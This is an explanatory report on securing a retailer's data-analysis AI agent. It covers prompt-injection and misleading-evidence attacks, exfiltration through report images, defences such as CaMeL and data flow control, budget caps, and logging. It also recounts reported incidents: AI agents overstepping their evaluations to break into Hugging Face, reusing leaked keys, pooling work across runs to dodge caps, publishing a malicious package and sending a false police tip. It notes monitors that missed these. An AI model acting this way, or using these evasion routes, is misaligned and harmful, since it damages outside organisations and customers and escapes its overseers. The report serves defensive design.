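| Delete refund records | Read-only access prevents it | Read-only access still prevents it, but the agent may be able to change outside systems |

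The false finding is the hardest of these to deal with. The agent already considered the supplier in step 5, so a report that blamed the supplier would look like ordinary analysis. The retailer might cancel a sound contract and keep the faulty size chart. A colleague who only read the report might not notice the error. Rerunning the queries would reveal it, because customers returned the supplier's shoes hardly more often than any others.

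An attacker can also get data out through the report. Willison points out that a request to load an image, or a link for the user to click, can carry stolen information. If the agent put a web image in its report, the manager's computer might request that image from the attacker's server, and the sandbox's network rules would not apply to that request. The retailer can avoid this by releasing reports as plain text or by having the harness remove images and links.

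### The three-element rule and the rule of two

Willison argues that data theft becomes easy when an agent combines three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated such theft, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Slack. The vendors fixed almost all of these problems promptly, usually by blocking the channel through which data could leave. This is some evidence that external communication is the easiest of the three to remove from a finished product.

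Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, a person should supervise the agent, or the company should use another reliable check. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's third element because it includes making changes, so the retailer needs both isolation and read-only access to remove that property. The agent still has the other two because it reads private records that contain strangers' comments.

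An agent can also move from one permitted pair to another. In Meta's example, the agent starts with internet access and no private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The refund agent could collect suppliers' sizing guides this way. But any hostile text from those guides would still be in its prompt when it read the sales data. The switch would therefore protect customers' addresses but not the conclusion of the agent's report. Meta acknowledges that its rule does not prevent misinformation in an agent's answer.

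### Tests on agents that query databases

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether database permissions can stop this kind of attack. One agent in the system turned questions into SQL, another sent emails, and a third coordinated the two. The attacker could add text to a public table of employees but had no access to a private table of social security numbers. A user with access to both tables then asked ordinary questions, such as which department somebody worked in. An attack counted as successful only if the social security numbers reached the attacker's email address.

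The experiment included 3,000 runs of each of five models. GPT-4.1-mini leaked the numbers once every 4 to 9 questions on average, depending on the size of the database and on whether the attacker knew its structure. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked them once every 9 to 20 questions, and GPT-4.1 once every 17 to 56. OpenAI's o4-mini leaked them in only one of the six conditions, about once in 500 questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked them. The permissions worked as designed in every case, because the agent was using the access of the person who asked. Without the email agent, the numbers could not have reached the attacker by that route.

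These models are from 2025, so the rates are out of date. The planted text also did damage that a blocked connection would not prevent. When it was present, o4-mini almost never leaked anything, but the share of ordinary questions it answered correctly fell from 100 per cent to between 76 and 91 per cent. In a sandbox, the same failure would produce a missing or confused finding.

Claude Sonnet 4 had no failures in the earlier set-up, but it sometimes complied after Naik and colleagues removed the email agent and changed the planted instruction to one to copy the private data into the public table. It did so about once in 78 questions with the smallest database and once in 500 with the largest. A database account without write permission would have blocked the copying, whichever model was used.

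*Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests closer to the refund analysis. The researchers attacked four open-source and two commercial data agents, using databases from fields such as finance and online retail. Some attacks were in the data and others came from a malicious user. The aim was to hijack the agent into an unauthorised action or output, mislead it into reporting a wrong figure, or waste computing resources.

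Only one of 150 attempts to hijack Databricks Genie Code, one of the commercial products, succeeded. Misleading it was much easier. Two techniques that used planted evidence brought its reported figure to within 10 per cent of the attacker's target in 80 per cent of cases. The rates for the other product, Google's BigQuery agent, were 84 and 88 per cent, although Wang and colleagues gave it the planted evidence as plain text to make sure that the agent saw it. Each technique had only 25 test cases, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between the success rates for hijacking and misleading Genie Code is too large to be due to chance.

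The gap probably exists because misleading evidence need not look like a command. In one example from Wang and colleagues, analysts should use the figures in a revenue column as stored, according to its official description, but a planted file contains an instruction to multiply all revenue by 1.5. An agent that has learned to refuse suspicious orders may accept this instruction because it looks like a business definition. Wang and colleagues trace the error to the lack of any rule about which source takes precedence. The retailer could supply one, for example by ranking its own table descriptions above anything in a supplier's file.

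The same study also tested isolation directly, which few studies do. In three of the open-source systems, between 3 and 9 per cent of hijacking attempts affected the host computer, the network or files outside the permitted workspace. The fourth system, DB-GPT, ran its code in a Docker container. About 11 per cent of attempts on it had effects inside the container, and none affected anything outside it.

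DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, contrasts agents that write to shared systems with read-only agents, whose mistakes produce wrong answers. This is a fair description of accidental errors, but an outsider who plants evidence in the data can choose which wrong answer the company receives.

### Filters and warnings

The defences that are easiest to add leave the agent's design unchanged and are meant to make the model ignore hostile text. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) tested four of them on an agent that used GPT-4o for banking tasks. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, first on the original tasks and then on an extended set.

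| Defence | Original tasks | Extended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 11.4% |
| Marking where outside text begins and ends | 7.0% | 10.3% |
| Repeating the user's request after the data | 0% | 7.3% |
| Using a detector to look for injected instructions | 0% | 1.5% |
| Limiting the agent to tools that the task needs | 3.1% | 1.0% |

Repeating the request appeared to be a perfect defence on the original tasks, but not when the tasks changed. A company that tested it only on the original tasks would have badly overestimated its value.

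Limiting the tools worked best on the extended tasks, but it would do little for the refund agent, which has only a query tool and Python and needs both. A detector suits exploratory analysis better because it does not restrict the agent's methods. Its main drawback is false alarms. If it removed every comment that sounded like a command, the agent might never see the customer comment "Stop selling these shoes until you fix the sizes".

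Combining defences reduces the share of attacks that succeed. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), 73.2 per cent of attacks succeeded against undefended models. A content filter reduced that to 41.0 per cent, stricter separation of instructions from data to 23.4 per cent, and the complete set of defences to 8.7 per cent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded were the more sophisticated ones, which a determined attacker would use. Willison considers a filter that catches 95 per cent of attacks a failure by the standards of web security.

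### Tracking where data came from

Another approach accepts that the model may be fooled and uses ordinary software to control what the untrusted text can affect. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, separates the model that plans from the model that reads. For the refund question, it might work like this:

1. A planning model sees the manager's question but none of the data. It writes a short program that fetches October's shoe refunds, sorts the comments by type of complaint, counts each type and writes a report.
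2. A second model reads the comments. It has no tools, and it can only return values in the form that the program requested, such as one of five types of complaint.
3. The software that runs the program labels each value with its origin. The count of sizing complaints, for instance, gets a label showing that it depends on customers' text.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against a policy. The policy might allow the count in the report but refuse to email anything derived from customer records to an outside address.

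A hostile comment cannot add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never read the comment. The comment can still make the second model sort complaints wrongly, so CaMeL protects the sequence of actions better than it protects the findings.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) examines the design for business use and presents it as a complement to sandboxing. If a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can make the agent send confidential data in a plausible message. CaMeL adds a check on where the message's contents came from. This check matters less to the retailer, whose agent cannot send email. The paper also reports that some features of the restricted Python CaMeL uses make programs hard to analyse in advance, which prevents strong guarantees about where information will flow.

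The larger drawback for exploratory work is that the plan comes before the data, as in a fixed reporting pipeline. The retailer could loosen the design by letting the planning model see totals, dates and reason codes from a fixed list, and then write a new plan. These values leave very little room for a hidden instruction. They would have been enough for the refund analysis, which found the size chart without relying on any comment, but this method would be poor at finding a problem that customers describe only in their own words.

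The Columbia group puts the tracking inside the database. Ordinary access control determines whether an account can read a table. As *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) explains, a data flow policy also depends on how a query combines the records it reads. Summers (2026), in *Data Flow Control*, describes a working version based on provenance, the record of which input rows contributed to each row of a result:

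1. An administrator writes a policy that names a table, a condition and what to do if a result fails the condition. One sample policy requires every row of a result to draw on more than one person's records.
2. The agent submits a query.
3. Software rewrites the query so that the database also calculates whatever the policy needs, in this case the number of different people behind each row.
4. The database removes the rows that fail, or cancels the query if the policy requires that.

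The database applies the policy to every query it covers, whatever the model has read or is trying to do. This barely slows queries on average across five database systems, whereas recording full provenance can make a query up to 10,000 times slower. Asking a model to check queries is much less reliable. According to *Agentic Data Environments*, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 0.4 out of 1 on a combined measure of missed violations and false alarms, even though the policy was trivial. In a simpler test by Summers, GPT-5.2 judged every case correctly but took about a hundred times as long as the database.

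How well a policy works depends on its wording. The sample policy would have returned nothing in step 2, when the agent looked at twenty individual refunds, which is an ordinary way to get to know the data. Yet it would allow a query for the alphabetically last comment among all customers, because that query draws on everyone's records, even though the result is one customer's exact words. To keep comments away from the model, the retailer could withhold permission to read that column. Data flow control is more useful for rules that column permissions cannot express, such as allowing a seller's product names in a sales table but not in any result that goes into a prompt.

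The working version also checks each query separately, so it would allow both of the maternity-clothes counts that together exposed one customer. Preventing this would require tracking information as it moves through SQL, Python, files and prompts. The Columbia group's *Agentic Data Environments* describes such tracking as an open research problem. The refund agent does much of its work in Python, where the database can no longer track what happens to the data.

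### Newer models and low success rates

Developers now train models to resist injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that provides the best evidence on whether the problem will disappear as models improve. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed in most scenarios, an attack had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer.

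The attacks' success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training seems to help. When the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks, 45 per cent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. But across companies, a model's general ability was a poor guide to its resistance, and even against Claude Opus 4.5 at least one attack succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios. In the more recent *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), an automated attacker that adapted its attempts succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios, and an existing method succeeded in 2.

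The software around the model also affects how often hijacking succeeds. Wang and colleagues ran the same open-source agent with four models. Hijacking succeeded in 41 per cent of attempts with DeepSeek-V3.2 and in 21 to 23 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The rate at Databricks was far lower, at one success in 150, which Wang and colleagues attribute to strong policy instructions that stay in force throughout a session.

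At a success rate of 0.5 per cent, about five attacks would succeed if 1,000 of the retailer's runs each encountered a different attack of that quality. The retailer's actual risk could be much lower, because most runs would contain no hostile text, and because the competitors could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn.

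The risk could also be higher, because the 0.5 per cent includes the failed attempts people made while looking for an attack that worked. A real attacker can search in private, on the same commercial model, and submit only the successful text. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated attacks that had already beaten a Claude or GPT model, at least half beat the same model again.

How much a low rate matters also depends on whether the company can undo the harm. If an injected comment leads to a false finding in one report out of several hundred, a reviewer may still catch it before promotion. But if a single attack sent out the addresses of 8 million customers, the retailer could not get them back, so it should keep the connection blocked even if its model resists nearly every attack.

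## What is known about limits on money, time and computation

A planted comment can also waste a company's money by starting the agent on a long series of pointless queries. A question that the data cannot answer may do the same without any attacker. The budget is meant to limit the waste in both cases.

### What a company can cap

| Cap | What can enforce it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
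| Tokens | The harness, from the counts that the model's provider reports | Tokens differ in price, and database queries cost extra |
| Money | The harness, from a price list, or the provider, through a limit on the account | Charges from other services may arrive later |
| Elapsed time | The computer that hosts the sandbox | Parallel work can spend a lot in a few minutes |
| Steps | The harness | One step can be a glance at a table or an hour of computation |
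| Rows or data scanned | The database, or a gateway in front of it | Any number of small queries |
| Simultaneous agents | The program that starts them | The total spent over a day |

Telling the agent to spend no more than 20 dollars is not a cap, because the agent can still spend more.

Token counts are a poor measure of cost. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) compared two programming agents, Codex and Claude Code. Codex processed more new tokens at every setting but cost less, because most of Claude Code's cost came from rereading stored text. A cap on new tokens would have stopped the cheaper agent first. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that users also have to trust the provider's token count, because providers charge for hidden reasoning.

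The cap that will end a run is not always obvious. The refund analysis spent 3 dollars in 11 minutes, and the harness resends the whole history at every step. If the retailer paid full price for all of that history, spending would grow roughly with the square of the time, and a longer run would reach the 20-dollar cap after about 28 minutes. If spending instead continued at a steady rate, the 30-minute cap would stop the run at about 8 dollars.

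### What happens when a run reaches its limit

*ASPIRE* (Derner, Kubalík and Babuška, 2026) describes an agent that derives equations for physical systems, such as a mobile robot, from measurements. By default, each round of work is limited to 60 model responses, 3,600 seconds and 10 dollars. The harness enforces these limits and, when a round reaches one, evaluates whatever equations the agent has delivered so far.

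None of the 30 published runs reached a limit. No run used more than 52 responses, 2,242 seconds or 3.38 dollars. The limits were therefore loose enough not to disturb ordinary work, but the runs provide no evidence of how good the results are when a limit cuts the work short. The limits also apply to each round, and a user can ask for several, so five rounds could cost 50 dollars.

*Auto-Research Agent on MSA Organization to Improve Protein-Protein Complex Structure Prediction* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that chooses which related protein sequences to feed into AlphaFold 3, a system that predicts how proteins fit together. The agent has separate budgets of 600 language model calls and 60 AlphaFold 3 submissions. Each submission took about 8 minutes on one graphics processor, so all 60 would take about 8 hours. With a single combined budget, the agent could have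 used nearly all of it on predictions and had little left for interpreting them.

When the model calls run out, the software disables further analysis and submissions. It then allows up to two more calls for the agent to summarise its last round and choose one of the inputs it has already tested, as it is required to do. The first submission is always AlphaFold 3's standard input, so the agent can choose that if none of its own ideas worked. On average, the agent used about 7 submissions and between 115 and 141 calls, far below either limit.

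A hard stop suits a single query better than a whole run, because the agent can narrow a failed query and try again, whereas stopping a whole run could leave the manager with nothing. Prisma's *Built-in* documentation describes a component of the Prisma database toolkit that limits how many rows a query may read and how long it may take. A query that exceeds either limit fails and returns no rows.

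A forced summary avoids that but can present unfinished work as a finding. If the refund analysis had run out of money after step 5, the agent might have blamed the new shoe supplier in its summary, because it did not test that hypothesis until step 6. If the analysis had stopped after step 8, the report would have given the right cause but an inflated count. The harness can reduce this risk by stating in the report that the budget ended the run and requiring the agent to list the checks it had not made.

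The agent could also ask a person for more money. This would resemble the permission requests that Anthropic's users almost always approved, so a manager might soon approve extensions out of habit. A request that explains what the agent has tried and what it would do next is more like a plan, and users rejected plans much more often than single steps. Requests like this were not tested in any of these systems, so it is unclear whether managers would review them more carefully.

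### Why a cap on each run does not cap the total

Fifty runs with a cap of 20 dollars each can together spend up to 1,000 dollars. A company that wants to spend at most 500 dollars a day needs a second cap on total daily spending, and software that can stop every run when spending reaches that cap.

Software that enforces a spending limit never stops runs quite immediately. If *N* runs each spend *r* dollars a minute and the software checks the total every *d* minutes, they can spend up to *N* × *r* × *d* dollars over the limit before it stops them. For 50 runs that each spend a dollar a minute, with a check every minute, the excess is up to 50 dollars. If the provider reports spending ten minutes late, the excess could reach about 550 dollars, which is more than the daily limit itself.

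A harness can avoid the overspending by reserving money before each call. Without this step, forty agents could each find the same last dollar in the shared budget and spend it. Derner and colleagues paid 2 dollars per million input tokens and 10 dollars per million output tokens. At those prices, a call with a 100,000-token prompt and a reply of at most 10,000 tokens costs at most 30 cents. The harness deducts 30 cents from the budget, makes the call, and returns whatever the call did not use. If less than 30 cents is left, it does not make the call.

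A cap on each run does not limit total spending when agents can start other agents with caps of their own. Suppose every agent can spend 20 dollars and start three helpers. The first agent starts three, they start nine, and those start 27, so one question can lead to 40 agents spending 800 dollars. Another generation would bring the total to 2,420 dollars. Derner and colleagues prevent this by barring helpers from starting helpers and by counting whatever helpers use towards the limits of the original run. These rules were needed, since the agent started a helper in 27 of the 30 runs.

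Agents can also get around per-run caps by sharing work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents left notes in the package service, which let them pool the computing resources of runs that were supposed to be separate. An agent could continue from what another had discovered, so the cap on any one run was a poor measure of the effort behind the attack. A per-run budget therefore works only if the runs are isolated from each other.

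### How accuracy changes with effort

A company would lose little by setting a low cap if agents did most of their useful work early. Many models have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much they reason before acting, and several studies have varied it.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared cheap and expensive runs on programming tasks. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest runs to the next cheapest and then levelled off.

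The highest effort settings can even do harm. *Parthenon Law* (2026) tested agents on ten legal tasks. GPT-5.5 improved between medium and high effort, then got worse at the top setting. On a few tasks accuracy fell by more than half, because the extra reasoning entrenched a wrong approach. Ten tasks are too few to say how common this is, but the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a much larger comparison, found that higher effort reduced accuracy in most of its runs, according to *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*

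The comparison of Codex and Claude Code is the closest of these studies to the refund analysis, because its agents built models from data. More tokens reliably produced more code for a reviewer to check, but not better performance.

Low effort doesn't always save money, however, because failed runs cost money too. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) divided all the tokens an agent used by the number of tasks it solved. In one condition, Claude Sonnet 5 used 13,274 tokens per solved task at low effort and 9,741 at medium effort. Persistence also helped in the older experiments by Liu and colleagues, where letting two small models make more attempts at a database question, or take more steps, raised their success rates by 14 to 70 per cent.

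Extra attempts help only if the agent can recognise the best one. On one set of proteins, the best input that Zhang, Bao and colleagues' agent tested scored 0.035 higher than the standard input on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The input the agent chose scored only 0.020 higher, so the agent lost about 41 per cent of the improvement it had found. Showing the agent the true score would have removed nearly all of that loss, but a company with an open question doesn't have a true score.

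The effect of a step limit also depends on the model's effort setting. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested ten models on computer tasks with a limit of 20 steps. Higher effort significantly improved five of them but made one worse. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 13.5 to 3.0 per cent. It used up its steps on repetitive reasoning and hit the limit in 91.9 per cent of its failed rounds. A company that raises the effort setting without checking its step limit could therefore get fewer answers while spending more.

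Guessing how hard a question is would be a poor way to set the cap. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, experts' ratings of difficulty only weakly predicted how many tokens an agent used. Of the tasks that experts thought would take a person less than 15 minutes, 6.7 per cent used more tokens than the average task they thought would take over an hour. Records of past runs are probably a better guide. ASPIRE's 10-dollar limit, for example, is about three times the cost of its most expensive published run.

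A cap also cuts off the end of a run, while much of the waste is spread through it. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a model mark text that repeated known information, fetched it again or padded the output. Deleting such text during the runs removed 41 to 46 per cent of the agent's reasoning and largely preserved its performance on two benchmarks. They separately counted detours, which are explorations that were reasonable at the time but turned out to be unnecessary. The supplier hypothesis in the refund analysis was a detour, and a company that wants exploratory analysis has to pay for some detours.

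### The load on the database

Agents that explore a database send it many small queries, often nearly identical. When Liu and colleagues had a model make 50 independent attempts at each question, often less than 10 to 20 per cent of the component operations in its queries were distinct. A database that reused earlier results could avoid much of the repeated work.

*Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads* points to a bottleneck in the catalogue of tables and columns that all users share. An agent has to check this catalogue before it can query a table, and when there are hundreds of simultaneous lookups, queries may have to wait for access to it. A cap on rows scanned would not prevent this, because each lookup reads very little.

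*AI-to-SQL Guardrails With Read Replicas, Query Budgets, and EXPLAIN Gates* (2026), a developer's blog post, warns that a read-only query can look fine in review and still overwhelm a replica. It recommends inspecting the database's plan for a query before running it. PostgreSQL can produce this plan and estimate the work involved without executing the query. The estimate can be badly wrong, so the harness still needs a time limit on queries.

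The time limit should be outside the agent's control. PostgreSQL has a setting that cancels slow queries, but the session can normally change it, as it can the read-only setting. The limit on how many connections an account may open is harder to bypass, because an ordinary account cannot raise its own limit. PostgreSQL typically accepts 100 connections in total, so fifty agents with two each would leave none for anyone else.

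A company can also reduce the load without refusing any queries. When Liu and colleagues told an agent in advance which columns were relevant, the average number of queries per run fell by 18 per cent. They suggest the database could give an agent an estimate of the resources a query would use, so that the agent can narrow the query, for example to one region rather than the whole country.

### Whether a budget also limits harm

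OpenAI's analysis of why its agents broke into Hugging Face provides the best evidence that a budget can prevent more than overspending. Before the incident, none of its models had solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of all the tasks but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed in their notes to one another. OpenAI also says that agents using an extremely large amount of reasoning effort were the main drivers of the incident, and that some pursued riskier strategies as they used more. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), some of the models' reasoning allowances were far larger than those in OpenAI's products.

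Some agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the right answer. They had read online that the evaluation also checked how an agent found the answer, and they were trying to satisfy that check, which OpenAI's own version of the evaluation did not include. A time limit would have stopped them even if nobody had noticed the misunderstanding.

OpenAI's figures don't show exactly why long runs went wrong. A longer run gives an agent more chances to come across a security flaw, and an agent that has exhausted the permitted methods may also be more likely to use one. If the first explanation were the only one, and each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful action, the chance of at least one would be about 1 per cent in 100 steps and 0.5 per cent in 50, so halving the run would halve the risk. If the second explanation is also true, later steps are more dangerous, and cutting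 them would reduce the risk by more than half.

But an agent can do its worst damage in the first minutes of a run. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, and no budget that allows useful work would have prevented it. A budget only limits how many attempts an agent gets, so a company can't rely on a 20-dollar cap to protect its customers' data. Permissions and isolation limit what the agent can do in each attempt.

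Very tight caps might also cause some of the harm they are meant to prevent. An agent that knows it has only two steps left may skip the check that would have exposed a double count, or take a shortcut it would otherwise have avoided. This concern is plausible but not established, because none of these studies measured whether agents take more shortcuts as a limit approaches. An easy way to find out would be to run some of the same questions with a loose cap and a tight one, and compare how many checks the agent makes.

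### Giving the agent a way to stop

An agent that can finish only by delivering an answer has a reason to keep looking for one. OpenAI observed that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible, which it described as lacking a safe exit. It is now expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Its August account gives no results for this training.

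A company that doesn't train its own models can still design the harness so that the agent can end a run by reporting that the data do not answer the question, along with what it tried and what information is missing. The manager then has to accept this as a proper result, because telling the agent to try again would return it to the same impossible task.

This matters more for open-ended analysis than for tests. Anthropic can ask its testing partners to confirm that every task has a solution, but the retailer cannot know in advance whether its database contains the reason for the refunds. If the cause had been a video about shoe sizes on a site the retailer doesn't monitor, no query of its database would have found it.

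Agents might give up too easily. The retailer could check by mixing in past questions with known answers and questions it has made unanswerable by removing a table. An agent that stops on an answerable question is giving up too soon, and one that confidently answers an unanswerable question needs closer review. *ScrambleToolBench* similarly separates runs that hit its 100-action limit from runs in which the agent quit. The retailer could record that difference and use it to decide whether to raise the cap or improve the data.

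## What logs record and whether anyone reads them in time

One of the simplest facts a log can record is whether an agent quit or ran out of budget. A full log lets someone who was not there follow the run. It needs the prompts, reasoning, code and results, along with facts about the run as a whole, such as who asked the question and which outside addresses the sandbox could reach.

The entry for the double-counting query in step 8 of the refund analysis might look like this, with invented details:

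| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Run and action | Refund analysis, action 23 |
| Time and spending so far | 2 November, 10:14:07; 8 minutes, 2.10 dollars |
| Model and data | Exact model version; database snapshot of 1 November |
| Prompt | Stored in full in a separate file |
| Written reasoning | "The size chart changed on 7 October. Count October's shoe refunds under each chart." |
| Query | `SELECT chart, COUNT(*) FROM refunds JOIN size_charts USING (model) WHERE order_month = 'October' GROUP BY chart` |
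| Result | Old chart 18,500; new chart 19,600 |
| Hash of the previous entry | 9c41… |
| Hash of this entry | e07b… |

The two counts add up to 38,100, but step 4 found only 19,600 shoe refunds in October. The query matched each refund to every chart its shoe model had ever had, so it counted most refunds twice. A reviewer can work this out from the query and the totals without relying on the agent's explanation.

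Storing the exact prompt matters most in long runs, because the harness may replace old history with a summary to save space. In September Anthropic studied the run in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package. Researchers restarted the model from many points in the log, which they could not have done with a record of actions alone, and asked it whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging this rose from almost none just before the second summary to about 40 per cent just after it.

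### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

Code in the sandbox may be able to change any file there, so a log kept inside it is only as reliable as the agent. Even an agent that isn't hostile might delete the log while clearing disk space for a large table. The harness runs outside the sandbox and already handles every prompt and tool call, so it is the natural program to write the log. It should record each action before running it and add the result afterwards, so there is still a record if the action crashes the sandbox.

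The harness can record only what passes through it. If the agent runs a 200-line Python script, the harness records the script and its output, but not every file the script opened or every connection it tried to make. The host computer can record those, and the database can keep its own list of queries. Reviewers can also check these records against one another. A query in the database's list but not in the harness's log must have reached the database some other way.

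A hash chain makes later changes to the log visible. The harness calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*)

If someone later edits action 23 to hide the double count, its hash no longer matches. Recalculating that hash would break the link to action 24, and so on to the end of the log. An auditor can find the first mismatch by recalculating the whole chain.

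Someone who can rewrite the entire log can also recalculate every hash in the chain, and someone who deletes the last ten entries leaves a shorter chain that is still consistent. The retailer therefore has to regularly send the latest hash and the entry count to storage that the log's administrators cannot change. Append-only storage is suitable because it accepts new entries but prevents anyone from altering or deleting old ones for a set period. A hash chain still cannot reveal an entry that was false from the start or an action that the harness never recorded.

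### The log as another copy of customers' data

A log of everything the agent read contains a full copy of that data. The twenty comments from step 2 go into it, including anything customers wrote about their health. If a query returns a million rows, the log entry contains a million rows. The retailer destroys the scratch space after the run, but it may keep the log for years and show it to engineers, auditors and outside investigators. Append-only storage adds a legal difficulty because its entries can't be deleted, and a customer may have the right to make the company delete her data.

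One compromise is to keep prompts and query results in separate encrypted files and put only their hashes in the log. The company can then delete the files after a month without breaking the chain. It should add a random value to each file before hashing it, because otherwise someone could identify a short result, such as a phone number, by hashing every possible number. After that, a reviewer can see a deleted result only by rerunning the query, which works only while the snapshot still exists.

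When disclosing incidents, Anthropic said in July that it could release only one transcript, lightly redacted, because the others might expose the organisations its models had attacked. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) leaves out names and some details for similar reasons.

Agents can also use old records. According to OpenAI, on 19 July its agents found keys and code that earlier agents had left in readable storage, and used them to regain administrator access to the package service. That storage was not a log, but a log containing passwords would have been just as useful to them, so agents should not be able to read the logs of earlier runs.

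### How long it took to notice

A company can use a log to stop a harmful run, to discover one later, or to reconstruct what happened. To stop a run, a person or program has to react within minutes, and the deletion at PocketOS took only nine seconds. A company can take months to reconstruct a run, as long as the log is complete. OpenAI and Anthropic were slow to notice their 2026 incidents, but they published detailed reconstructions of them.

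| What the agents did | When | When the company noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took control of OpenAI's package service | 26 June | Alert on 27 June, but the run continued; staff recognised the compromise on 5 July | 1 day to the alert, 9 to recognition |
| Broke into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Alert on 19 July; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | 8 to 9 days from the start |
| Attacked outside systems in an Anthropic evaluation | January | August | About 7 months |
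| The earliest of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July | April | 24 July | About 3 months |
| Sent a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |

OpenAI had alerts but did not act on them in time. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the shared notes and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected an agent scanning the research network. Investigators traced the scan to the cyber evaluation and saw that agents were exchanging notes, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

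OpenAI says that even after the outage in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the notes. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

Anthropic's main problem was that hardly anyone was reading the transcripts. Anthropic acknowledged in August that it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the evaluations had finished. It began searching for incidents on 23 July and found three the next day. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed anything either, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

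Nobody reading a log stopped any of these runs. The agent in the January case ran until it used up its computing budget, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. Mythos 5's session timed out while it was preparing another malicious package. The quickest responses came from automatic filters on the receiving systems. PyPI removed the package within about an hour, and a spam filter caught the police tip.

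The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. They say Anthropic told them about the tip on 7 October, nine days after finding it.

### Two searches and a missing batch

In July, Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It used an AI agent to save time, and the search missed a batch of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff came across that batch, which included the January case, in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems and is investigating the incidents.

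Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first selected the 9.2 million, or 1.9 per cent, that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. A person spending 30 seconds on each of the 481 million transcripts would need about 4 million hours, or more than 2,200 working years.

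Finding four known incidents again is only a modest test of the search, and the result applies only to the kind of incident the search targeted. Anthropic later extended its review from closed cybersecurity tests to tests on the live web and its own use of Claude, as ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* describes. The extended review found the less serious cases disclosed in October, and Anthropic expects to disclose more as it scans further transcripts, according to Search Engine Journal.

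Given the missing batch, one easy precaution is to have the harness record the result of each run's connection test in a fixed field of the log. A simple database query can then find every run that had internet access, so nobody has to infer access from the agent's prose.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that legal duties to report an incident start only when the company knows about it. A company that never searches its logs may therefore have nothing to report, which gives it little incentive to search them.

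### How much reading a company can do

Suppose the retailer comes to rely on its agents and starts 50 longer runs a day, each with 400 actions. At 30 seconds an action, reading all the logs would take 50 × 400 × 30 = 600,000 seconds, or about 167 hours. That is a day's work for 21 people, and 30 seconds is not much time to understand a query that joins several tables.

One person working eight hours could read 960 of the 20,000 actions, or 4.8 per cent. A random sample of that size would give a good estimate of how often agents make common mistakes, such as leaving out a date filter, but it would have only about a 1 in 21 chance of including any particular harmful action. The reviewer would probably do better to read the queries behind each report's main figures and any query that returned names or addresses.

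Software can instead screen every action. When Anthropic described how it built auto mode, the automated check in Claude Code, it reported that the check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real overeager ones. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, the retailer would get about 80 false alarms a day, which one person could investigate in under seven hours at five minutes each. Ending a run at every alarm would be far more disruptive, because a run of 400 actions has about an 80 per cent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.996^400). Auto mode instead refuses the single action, tells the agent why and lets it continue. After three refusals in a row, it asks the user.

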